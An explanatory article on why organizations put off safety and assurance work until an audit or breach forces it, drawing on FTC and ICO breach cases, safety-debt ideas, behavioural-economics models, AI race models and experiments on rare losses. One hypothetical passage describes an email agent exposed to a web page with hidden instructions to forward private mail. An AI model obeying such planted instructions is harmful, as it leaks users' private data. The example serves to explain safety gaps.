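# Why organizations defer safety work until an external audit forces it

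## What deferred safety work is

Organizations that run software, factories, aircraft or hospitals have to test, inspect, repair, monitor and keep records, both to keep their operations safe and to show that they are safe. This work produces nothing they can sell, and skipping a month of it usually has no visible effect. Economists, psychologists and organizational researchers have asked why managers postpone it even when they agree it is necessary, and why they so often rush to do it after an accident or before an inspection. The same questions now arise for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

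### One backlog item, from 2020 to 2022

Illuminate Education sells American schools software for attendance, testing and student records. According to *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc.*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, an outside firm that Illuminate paid to assess its security every year gave the company a C in January 2020. One major weakness the assessors listed was poor control over who could log in and what they could do, and they supplied a plan for correcting it. In February 2021, they found the same weakness. Illuminate settled the case, so these remain allegations.

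One of the logins belonged to an employee with administrator rights who had left in April 2018, and nobody had disabled it. On December 27, 2021, an intruder used it to enter Illuminate's cloud systems, moved around for 13 days without setting off an alarm, and copied database backups that held personal information on more than 10.1 million students. The company noticed on January 8, 2022, because several of its websites had gone down, and it later agreed to pay a ransom.

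The company turned to the list only then. According to the FTC, Illuminate did not remove inactive accounts or enforce a second login step on its cloud services until at least April 2022, and it had no full plan for handling incidents until at least November 2022. It drew up a complete map of the student data it held only after the Commission had begun to investigate. The FTC described the missing measures as "readily available, and relatively low-cost". The FTC (2025) put the proposed settlement out for public comment until January 5, 2026. The FTC's final order requires Illuminate to run a comprehensive security program, delete data it does not need and follow a public schedule for deleting the rest.

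Outside assessors had therefore found the problem almost two years before the breach, and found it again a year later, but it still wasn't fixed. Only Illuminate had to act on the assessors' findings. The FTC notes that students, parents and school districts had no independent way of learning about them.

### Assurance work, deferral and trigger

Assurance work is testing, inspection, maintenance, monitoring and documentation that show a system is safe or keep it safe, without adding to what it produces. It includes deleting a former employee's login but not building a new report for teachers. Some jobs do both, such as replacing an obsolete server with one that is safer and faster. Accountants make a similar distinction for buildings and equipment. The National Academies cite a 1996 definition of maintenance from the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes the accounting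 rules for US federal agencies. The definition covers work that keeps an asset in acceptable condition and excludes work that expands its capacity or upgrades it for new needs.

Deferral means postponing assurance work that the organization knows about and has accepted that it should do. FASAB's *SFFAS 42* (2020) uses a slightly wider definition, which counts maintenance as deferred if it was "not performed when [it] should have been" or when it was scheduled. Unlike a schedule, which anyone can check, "should have been" leaves room for argument about whose standard applies. The narrower definition is more useful for a study of motives, because an organization that never agreed to do a job has not put it off. Acceptance can take the form of a schedule, an internal rule or a promise to a customer. According to the FTC, Illuminate made such a promise in January and October 2020, when it told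 education authorities in New York State that it corrected any material vulnerabilities it identified in a timely manner.

A trigger is an event, such as an accident, disclosure, inspection or deadline, that reveals the consequences of leaving the work undone. Illuminate's first trigger was a set of websites going down, and the second was the federal investigation.

### Ignorance, accepted risk and unsolved problems

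A safety gap can stay open for reasons other than deferral, and the explanations and remedies differ accordingly.

The organization may not know about the gap. South Staffordshire, a British water company, is hard to classify. Details of a serious flaw in Windows servers became public in August 2020. In May 2022 two of the company's central servers still lacked the patch, and an intruder who had entered through a phishing email exploited the flaw, although it did not cause the breach. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, asked for the company's vulnerability scans from September 2020 to May 2022, but there were none, internal or external, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026). Late in 2021 a contractor was monitoring 5% of the company's IT environment. The company may well not have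 known, then, that the two servers were open to attack. But scanning is itself assurance work, and ignorance that comes from not looking can result from an earlier deferral. Whether it did here depends on whether anyone at the company had accepted that the scans were due, and the regulator made no finding on that.

Deferring safety work also differs from making a reasoned decision to live with a risk. Capita, a large British outsourcing company, shows how hard it can be to recognize such a decision from outside. Its most powerful administrator accounts could log in to ordinary servers, where traces of their passwords stayed in memory. An intruder who took over one of these servers could use those traces to take control of a whole section of the network. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses,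 reported the problem on August 2, 2022. Testers found it in another part of the business on January 11, 2023 and rated it a high risk. A re-test on February 13 showed the August finding was still open. Capita closed the January finding on March 22, the day an intruder got in. The August finding was still outstanding on March 31, when the intruder, who had copied data on more than 6.6 million people, released ransomware.

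During the recovery, Capita ran a Microsoft script that sets up the first stage of separating administrator accounts. The ICO saw "no practical reason" why the company could not have done this or something equivalent sooner. It accepted that a complete fix across such a large network is complex and potentially costly, and Capita had already drawn up a costed program for part of it. The ICO did not determine why Capita had delayed, writing that it "either failed to address it, or assumed the risk for it". Capita admitted the infringements and agreed to pay £14 million.

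Outsiders need a record to tell an accepted risk from a postponed repair. An organization that has accepted a risk should be able to produce a document, written before the external audit, that shows who made the decision, why, and until when it applies. An explanation written afterwards is much weaker evidence.

Safety work counts as deferred only if a finding that it was needed reached somebody whose job was to act on it. The ICO applied a broader test to Capita, concluding that the company was aware of the problem or ought to have been. Capita had told the ICO that its business units managed their own penetration tests and that nobody could analyze the reports as a whole. But its own rules required every unit to send those reports to a central security office, which was to record the weaknesses and track the repairs.

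Nobody yet knows how to do some safety work. An organization cannot defer a repair that has no known method, but it can choose to defer the research that might find one, and to go ahead with a product that needs such a method. This matters a great deal for AI but little for Illuminate or Capita, whose fixes were standard practice.

Work left undone for lack of time is harder to classify. The 2026 edition of the yearly data breach study by Verizon, the American telecoms company, covered more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reported that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's researchers put this down to "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". The surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws cannot be the reason,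 because the data predate it, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. The figures show that the backlog is large, but they don't separate organizations that ran out of time from those that spent it on something else. Both are deferring if they had accepted the job, and organizations decide through their budgets how many people are available for patching.

### Who examines the work

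In an internal audit, an organization's own staff check its work. At the end of 2022, Capita began replacing its internal security assessment with a method based on a published US framework. The ICO asked for the latest results for the units that had lost data, received none, and found no evidence that anyone had ever audited the security of those units. Capita had run 139 penetration tests in about a year, but none covered the affected systems because those systems did not meet the company's own criteria for a test. An organization that alone decides what to check can run many checks and still miss the areas with problems.

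An external audit is an examination by people outside the organization against a stated standard. The organization itself often commissions and pays for the audit, as Illuminate did with its yearly assessments. It then usually agrees the scope with the auditor, receives the report and decides what to do about it. The auditors bring a fresh perspective and perhaps more candor, but they can't require the organization to act on their findings.

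An inspection is an external audit by a public authority that can impose penalties. The authority can demand documents, choose what to examine, and act on its findings without the organization's agreement. Both the FTC and the ICO had such powers, but in these cases they used them after the data was gone. An authority that arrives after an accident can force repairs and punish the delay. To get the work done earlier, it has to inspect before an accident, or managers have to believe that it will.

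### Safety debt

Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the later cost of shortcuts in writing software. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) links particular kinds of technical debt to safety and security problems in AI systems; missing documentation, for instance, limits what outsiders can understand of a model's design. In *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026), Wallich and Douglas extend the idea to safety as a whole. Safety debt is the cost, at a given time, of closing the gaps between a system's safety measures and those its safety claims require.

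The debt's principal is the cost of closing the gap today, and its interest is the extra cost that builds up while the gap stays open. Exposure is the harm the gap could allow in the meantime. All three arise when a chatbot becomes a tool-using agent. Suppose a company releases a chatbot that can only write text. It claims the product is safe, citing a filter on harmful answers and tests of single conversations. Some months later, it lets the same model read a customer's email, browse the web and send messages. The filter works as well as before, but the safety claim now has to cover actions as well as words. A web page might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to forward private mail, and the company hasn't tested for that. It also hasn't limited what the agent may do without asking or arranged to log what it does.

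Suppose closing these gaps before launch would take the team six weeks, which is the principal. The company launches anyway, and within a year its customers have built routines that rely on the agent's unrestricted access. Limits that would have inconvenienced nobody at launch would now break those routines, and the tests have to cover many more combinations of tools. The job now takes ten weeks, and the additional four are interest. Exposure has grown separately, because the agent can now reach thousands of mailboxes instead of a few dozen. The debt arose without any of the original safety code getting worse, because the product changed and the safety work did not keep up.

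Some of this debt is worth taking on. If the company first tries the agent for two weeks with twenty of its own employees, on test accounts that hold no private mail, there is almost no exposure and little interest builds up. The trial may also show that the product is useless, in which case the six weeks of work would have been wasted. Waiting is reasonable as long as the gain from going ahead is larger than the interest plus the expected harm to everyone. It becomes a problem when the trial turns into the product and nobody redoes this comparison. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits, makes that more likely.

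Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt: AI capabilities and uses shift unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, most of the harm falls on third parties, and adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit the gap. Harm to third parties and exploitation by an adversary both occurred at Illuminate, where the students bore the loss and a thief found the open login. The other two reasons are more specific to AI, and they make it harder to distinguish work that a company has postponed from work that it cannot yet do.

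Their remedy is a debt register made up of "debt cards", each linking a safety claim to its evidence and to the organization's decisions about it. Developers would use the register to add up gaps from the bottom of the organization and to predict how evidence will go stale, as the chatbot's test results did. The register would also provide the dated record that Capita lacked, which would help distinguish accepted risks from neglected ones. It is less certain that the register would speed up repairs, because Illuminate had a written list of its weaknesses and a plan for almost two years.

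### Three claims to test

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply in response. A framework records what the company accepts it should do, so outsiders can compare it with what the company did and when.

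The usual view of deferred safety work rests on three claims. The most basic is that organizations systematically postpone assurance work. The Illuminate and Capita cases can't establish this, because both came to public notice because of something going wrong. That requires evidence that also covers organizations where nothing went wrong. The second claim is that outside audits cause organizations to do the work. Illuminate's assessors had no such effect, so the claim may be true of inspections but not of audits that organizations commission themselves. Audits may also just coincide with work that would have happened anyway, so testing the claim requires comparing audited organizations with similar unaudited ones. The third claim is that some commitment devices work. These are arrangements made in advance that penalize later postponement or make it impossible. If they work, organizations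 that adopt them should finish the same jobs earlier than comparable organizations without them.

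## Economic models of why the work is put off

Economists explain deferral in two ways. In some models, a manager wants the work done but keeps postponing it because the burden is immediate. In others, managers calculate correctly and postpone the work because someone else bears most of the loss, or because their pay, competition or investors reward delay. These explanations call for different remedies, but the resulting behavior can look the same from outside.

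A hypothetical example makes the models easier to compare. A company has accepted that it should tighten control over its administrator accounts. The work costs 100 units, whether done now, next quarter or next year. Each quarter of delay adds 20 in expected loss, for instance from a 1% chance of a break-in that does 2,000 of damage. An owner who bore the whole loss and cared about next year as much as today would do the work at once, because waiting a year would save nothing and add 80 in expected loss.

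### Present bias

Most economic models assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, so someone who prefers one date to a later one goes on preferring it as both approach. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, suggest that people don't behave like this. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 came most would put it off. To describe this they use a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised in 1968 to study how one generation treats the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied consumers with preferences of this kind and found that they have a motive to restrict their own later choices. A person values a payoff now (u₀), one next period (u₁) and so on as:

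U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ measures ordinary patience. The factor β, which also lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight given to all future outcomes by the same proportion, whether they are a week or a decade away. If β is 1, there is no bias toward the present.

Suppose the manager responsible for the accounts has a β of 0.7 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, a δ of 1. Doing the work now feels like 100. Waiting until next quarter adds an expected loss of 20, which brings the total cost to 120, but this feels like only 0.7 × 120 = 84. Next quarter is therefore the most attractive date, and she sincerely plans to do the work then. When that quarter arrives, she faces the same choice and postpones again, and she will never do the work if she always expects to do it next quarter. After five quarters, the expected losses equal the cost of the work.

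O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive. Her bias need not be large, since any β below 0.83 makes a one-quarter delay attractive here. With a β of 0.7, she would act only if the quarterly loss exceeded about 43.

A manager who foresees her own bias tolerates a wait of two quarters, which feels like 0.7 × 140 = 98, but not a wait of three, which feels like 112. She does the work as soon as she realizes that it would otherwise wait three quarters, so the delay adds at most 40. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films get better every week. With a β of one half, he writes the report on the last Saturday and misses the best film if he is unaware of his bias, but writes it on the second if he foresees the bias. An unbiased person writes it on the first.

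Partial awareness may not help much. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) shows that for any degree of overconfidence about one's future self-control, there are tasks that a person will postpone forever. The accounts job is such a task for a manager who believes that her β will be 0.72 in future when it will really be 0.70. She expects her later self to tolerate a delay of only one quarter, so she concludes that the work will be finished within two quarters even if she puts it off today. She finds that delay acceptable, and she repeats the same reasoning each quarter, so the work is never done.

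The same paper also shows that a better option can stop a person from carrying out a good one. Suppose the system has five years left, and the company can choose either the full repair or a quick script that costs 20 and removes 12 of the 20 in quarterly loss. If the script were the only option, the manager would run it today for 20, because waiting a quarter would add 12 in losses and feel like 0.7 × 32 = 22.4. But the full repair is worth more over five years, so she plans to do that next quarter instead. She keeps postponing it for more than two years, until the system has too little life left to justify it, and then runs the script. Capita may fit this pattern, since it had a costed program and a script it did not use.

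These models describe one person, but companies have colleagues, calendars and budget meetings that could correct one person's bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that outside deadlines and learning from one's own broken plans end delay in practice. They suspect that this learning is slow and does not carry over from one task to the next. It may be slower still in an organization that moves its managers around, because each new manager inherits the task without the memory of having postponed it.

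### What an audit date changes

If an external audit comes at the end of the second year, undone work will then cost the company M, which is the total of the last quarter's expected loss, any penalty, and the repair itself if the auditors can insist on it. In each of the first seven quarters, the naive manager compares 100 for acting now with 84 for acting next quarter, so she waits. In the eighth, she can no longer plan to act a quarter later, so she compares 100 with 0.7 × M and does the work only if M exceeds about 143. If she does, the company passes its audit after carrying 140 in avoidable expected loss.

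If the auditors can order the repair, the repair and the last quarter's loss account for 120 of M, and a penalty of about 23 is enough. If they can only report to the company, M may be close to zero, in which case the audit changes nothing. Illuminate's yearly assessments look like the second case.

A manager who foresees her own delay reasons backwards from the audit. She knows she would do the work in the eighth quarter if it were still undone. In the fifth quarter she would be unwilling to wait three more quarters, so she would do it then. By the same reasoning, she would not wait from the second quarter until the fifth, so she does the work in the second. That is a year and a half earlier than her naive colleague, who faces the same audit date. A last-minute rush therefore suggests that managers did not foresee their own delay.

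Unannounced inspections have a stronger effect on the naive manager. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-four chance of arriving each quarter, about as often as a yearly audit. Waiting then feels like 0.7 × (¼ × M + ¾ × 120), which exceeds 100 when M is above about 211. In that case, the manager does the work in the first quarter.

Penalties can also depend on how long the work has waited. In *Incentives for Procrastinators*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied how an employer should set such penalties when the cost of a task varies over time and only the person doing it knows the cost. The employer often cannot get procrastinators to do the task at the ideal time, and the best available scheme usually punishes delay more heavily as time passes. In a doctoral dissertation, Razumovskii (2026) found that a well-placed outside deadline partway through a project also helps people, whether or not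 they foresee their bias. People unaware of their bias would set no such deadline for themselves, and those partly aware of it would choose a poor one that can leave them worse off.

### Companies that bear only part of the loss

A company with no present bias (β = 1) can still defer the work if others bear most of the expected loss. For example, a company might bear only 2 of an expected loss of 20 a quarter, while its customers bear the other 18. Postponing a payment of 100 for the work saves the company 2.5 a quarter in financing costs, so it gains 0.5 by waiting. It gains the same amount every quarter, so it waits indefinitely. It would act at once if it bore more than an eighth of the loss.

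This company also does the work in the last quarter before an audit, provided M exceeds about 102.5. A rush before the auditors arrive therefore doesn't prove present bias. Making the company bear the full 20 would distinguish the two explanations, because the unbiased managers would then do the work immediately, while the naive manager with a β of 0.7 would still put it off.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a company may bear only part of a loss, even if courts hold it liable for all of it, because it can't pay out more than it has. In the paper's example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. If the company in the running example has assets of 200, a break-in that does 2,000 of damage can cost it only 200, a tenth of the loss. With a 1% chance of a break-in each quarter, its expected cost is 2 a quarter.

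Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and L the harm. The efficient level of care minimizes x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral company with assets y smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so chooses less care, or none if y is small enough. The distortion is weaker under a negligence rule, which makes the company pay only if it took less than due care. Because due care removes its liability, taking it can be worthwhile even for a company whose assets are somewhat less than L.

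Shavell's remedies all have limits. Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for the full expected loss through its premium. If the insurer can see whether the accounts are secure, the premium falls by 20 a quarter once the work is done, and the company does it. If the insurer can't see, the premium stays the same either way and the company loses even the small incentive it had. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. The utility might then skip extra safety inspections and staff training, which are assurance work that an insurer cannot easily observe from outside. An external audit could give the insurer this information, if the insurer gets to read it.

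A minimum asset requirement keeps out poor companies, including some that would have been willing to pay for the expected losses. Lawmakers can extend liability to parent companies, which helps if the parent has money and control over the subsidiary. Direct regulation is limited by the regulator's knowledge of which precautions to require, and criminal penalties are expensive to impose.

The judgment-proof problem concerns companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A rich company can also pay for only a small share of the harm it causes if its victims don't know that it harmed them or can't prove it, and requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets would not change that.

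### Work that nobody measures

The models so far treat the company as a single decision-maker. But even owners who bear the whole loss and want the work done may reward employees in a way that prevents it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between producing output, which the employer can measure, and maintaining a machine or other asset, whose condition the employer cannot measure.

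Suppose a site manager is content to work 40 hours a week, and head office wants her to spend 32 of them on output and 8 on maintenance. On a fixed salary, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she follows the request. If head office adds even a small bonus for output, each hour she moves from maintenance to output earns her money for no extra effort, so she moves all eight. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract for such an employee is a fixed wage, however accurately the employer can measure output.

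They propose two alternatives to flat pay. The employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. Or it can make the worker the owner of the asset, so that the worker bears the loss if it deteriorates. As evidence they cite fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profit.

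The extreme result depends on the assumption that an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding output can increase effort on both. Automated software tests may work this way, because they let programmers change code faster, but deleting former employees' accounts probably doesn't speed up anyone's output.

Measuring only part of the assurance work moves the problem to the parts that aren't measured. Capita would have scored well on the number of penetration tests it ran, yet those tests missed the systems that lost data. An employer who rewards the number of tests can expect staff to choose whatever is quickest to test.

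### Managers who serve the current share price

Investors can have the same effect on a whole company as a bonus has on an employee. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitasking problem of this kind, in which the choice is affected by how much the stock market currently emphasizes each. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) shows how managers can cut useful spending even when investors fully understand what the managers are doing.

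In this version of the accounts job, the company bears the full 20 and its manager is free of bias. Skipping the work raises this quarter's earnings by 100 and lowers next quarter's by 120, when the company does the work and has also suffered the extra loss. At an interest rate of 2.5% a quarter, the 120 is worth 117 today, so skipping loses money. But investors see only the extra 100 in earnings, not the skipped work. If they respond by raising their forecast for every later quarter by 10, the value of the shares rises by 400, which is what an extra 10 a quarter forever is worth at that interest rate.

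If a manager owns the shares and will sell 5% of them this quarter, skipping the work leaves her about 9 better off. She receives the extra 100 in earnings and 20 from the higher share price. She bears only 95% of next quarter's loss, and that portion is worth 111 today.

In Stein's model, investors know that managers do this, so they subtract 100 from reported earnings before they make a forecast. If an honest manager does the work anyway, earnings come in 100 lower than investors expected, they take this as bad news about the business, and the shares lose 400. Everyone would be better off if managers did the work and investors trusted them to, but each manager would then have a reason to cheat.

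In general, the manager borrows from next quarter as long as each unit borrowed costs less than (1 + r)(1 + πa/r)/(1 − π), where r is the interest rate, a is the share of an earnings surprise that investors add to their forecasts, and π is the fraction of shares she will sell. With the numbers above, that is about 1.29, so she accepts an implicit interest rate of up to 29% a quarter. Postponing the accounts job costs only 20%, so she postpones it.

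The mechanism applies only to spending that investors can't identify. They would notice if a company canceled a new factory, but testing and maintenance are usually lumped into operating costs. Pressure is also weaker on young companies whose later earnings are hard for investors to predict from current ones, because a is then small.

The economist Michael Jensen argued that a market nobody can systematically fool gives managers no reason to be short-sighted, and that stock market pressure mainly cuts waste. He cited a study that found share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment. Stein replied that such announcements are good news precisely when managers are too reluctant to invest, because any project they do approve must be excellent. The dispute is hard to settle from company accounts because they don't show the spending that matters most in the model. Stein also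 cites a survey in which American managers ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese managers ranked it last.

### Rivals in a race

A company may also fear that careful work will let a competitor finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

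When nobody knows any team's capability, a small cut in safety has two effects. It raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety given up, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. It also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

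The assumptions of a single prize and a single decision about safety are extreme, and they don't describe Illuminate or Capita, whose overdue repairs had little to do with being first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, self-interest alone makes them hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist. A calculation in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same structure. Against a careful rival, a firm's payoff is 59 if it is careful and 121.6 if it is careless and nothing goes wrong. Against a careless rival, those payoffs fall to 5.4 and 68. When firms must always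 be careful or always careless, mutual care is stable only if the chance of disaster is above about 52%, and mutual carelessness only if it is below about 92%.

Openness between rivals has opposite effects in these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if two teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so information only intensifies the competition. Repeated choice seems to better describe companies that release products every few months, and it favors outside audits that reveal how far each company has got.

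Audits alone may not slow the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, without penalties or a limit on speed. In the model, each company gains as much from speeding up as it did before the accord. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

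### When waiting is the right choice

A manager who waits keeps the chance to do the job better, or to find out that it was unnecessary. The models so far count only the losses from delay, but this chance can be worth more than the 20 a quarter that waiting costs. If there is a 30% chance that the company will scrap the system next quarter, waiting saves 30 on average and costs 20. Doing all assurance work immediately would waste a lot of money, some of which could pay for more urgent safety work.

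The case for waiting is stronger when tools are improving. Suppose the cost of the accounts job falls by 30% every quarter, from 100 to 70, 49, 34 and 24, while each quarter of delay adds 20 in losses. The total is then 100 for acting now, 90 after one quarter, 89 after two, 94 after three and 104 after four. The company should wait half a year, even if it bears all the losses itself. An inspector who forced it to act today would raise the total cost by 11.

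The same example shows that a good reason for waiting can easily become an excuse. The naive manager with a β of 0.7 also sees the cost falling, but she waits four quarters instead of two. Her total is 104, more than if she had ignored the new tools and done the work on the first day. Until the second quarter, nobody could tell her from a sensible manager. As with an accepted risk, a record written at the start can later show whether the delay was justified, if it states what the company is waiting for and the price at which it will act.

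For AI, the argument also depends on where better knowledge comes from. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate while companies or countries wait, and proposes an extension in which the rate depends on how much each invests in safety research. Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest depends on how much computing power a company gives to safety research. If most progress comes from doing the work, a company that postpones it also slows the learning it is waiting for. A company that delays a product but continues its safety research is in a much better position, because it keeps learning and does not expose its customers to risk in the meantime.

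### Predictions and remedies

Several of these explanations can apply to the same company, and fixing one problem may leave the others. For example, a firm that assigns testing to a separate salaried team will still underfund that team if customers bear nine-tenths of the loss.

| Explanation | When the company does the work | Remedy if the explanation is true |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias that the manager does not foresee | In the last quarter before a costly audit, even if the company bears the whole loss | Unannounced inspections, outside interim deadlines, penalties that rise with delay |
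| Present bias that the manager foresees | After a short delay, often well before the audit | A firm final deadline, or a commitment device that she chooses herself |
| The company bears little of the loss | Just before a costly audit, or at once if its share of the loss rises enough | Insurance with checks by the insurer, minimum assets, liability for parent companies, inspections with penalties |
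| Rewards for measured output | Hardly ever while the bonus lasts | Flat pay, or a separate job for assurance work |
| Concern for the current share price | When investors can see the spending, or managers plan to keep their shares | Separate reporting of assurance spending, longer holding periods for managers' shares |
| Rivalry | When its rivals must do it too, or the danger to itself is high | A common rule that binds every rival, with outside checks on progress |
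| Option value of waiting | When another quarter's wait would save less than it costs | A written condition and date for acting, with no penalty before then |

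## Experiments and surveys on how people treat rare losses

The manager in these models knows that each quarter of delay adds 20 in expected loss. A real manager has to estimate that figure, often from little more than her own experience of past quarters. Psychologists have found that people judging rare losses this way can underestimate the danger, so even a patient manager with good incentives may put the work off. Other researchers have asked executives what they would cut in a bad quarter, or checked whether voters reward prevention.

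### Learning the odds from experience

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare losses, even for someone who reasons well. If a loss has a 1-in-100 chance in each trial, the chance of seeing none in 20 trials is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In the accounts example, a trial is a quarter, so most managers would see no break-in in five years. A manager's chance of having seen one would pass 50% only after 69 quarters, which is more than 17 years.

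If the manager estimates the risk from her own five-year record, she can't arrive at the true expected loss of 20 a quarter. If she has seen no break-in, she puts the loss at zero and sees no point in the work. If she has seen one, she puts the chance at 1 in 20 and the loss at 100 a quarter, and orders the work at once. Across many such managers the estimates would average out correctly, but about four in five managers would do nothing and the rest would rush. Managers would therefore neglect the work until a break-in and then hurry to do it, even without present bias.

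In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how people choose after gathering such a record. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between two options. Half read a description of the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem.

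One problem resembles a decision about assurance work. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Among those who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people underweight rare events when they learn from experience.

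Most students stopped sampling early, with a median of 15 presses across the two buttons. On average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the loss problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

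Barron and Erev found the same tendency in 2003 with a design closer to working life, in which people choose repeatedly and every choice counts. Their task ran to 400 trials, according to *Description- versus experience-based choice*. In one problem, 63% preferred an 80% chance of 4 points to a certain 3. Only 20% had done so in a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, where subjects read a description of the odds. Over hundreds of trials, people will almost certainly experience an outcome that has a one-in-five chance, so not knowing about the bad result probably doesn't explain the preference in this problem.

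Psychologists disagree about how far a lack of data explains why people underweight rare events. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples account for it, because they usually contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that such sampling error is only part of the explanation. Records pooled from many companies would correct managers' estimates if managers only lack data, but better records may not be enough if managers also discount rare losses they have seen or forget them over time.

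Each point in the Haifa experiment was worth two cents, so the large loss was only 64 cents, and the students had little reason to press a button fifty times to avoid it. A company that pays for a risk assessment also has both a written estimate and years of uneventful experience, whereas neither group of students had both.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. If an intruder enters through a former employee's account, finds nothing worth stealing and leaves, the company has had a near miss. The intrusion is evidence of danger because it proves that the account still gives access. But managers may take the lack of damage as a sign that the controls are good enough.

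Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Participants read one of three versions, in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and rated both differently from the one who failed. An organization that judges its managers this way does not penalize them for a risky postponement unless harm follows.

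In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley studied what people do after learning of a near miss. In a computer task shown in their online supplement, participants planned a vehicle's daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Everyone saw data on failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident after a run of good luck. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of a break-in each quarter is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, an average of 3%. After a year without one, she should lower her estimate to 2.8%, and after five years to 2.2%. A quiet year is therefore only a weak reason to relax, and an intrusion that happened to do no damage isn't a reason to relax. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way, and concluded that people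 felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they assigned to failure. If that is right, a manager can read the correct probability in a company's risk assessment and still feel no urgency.

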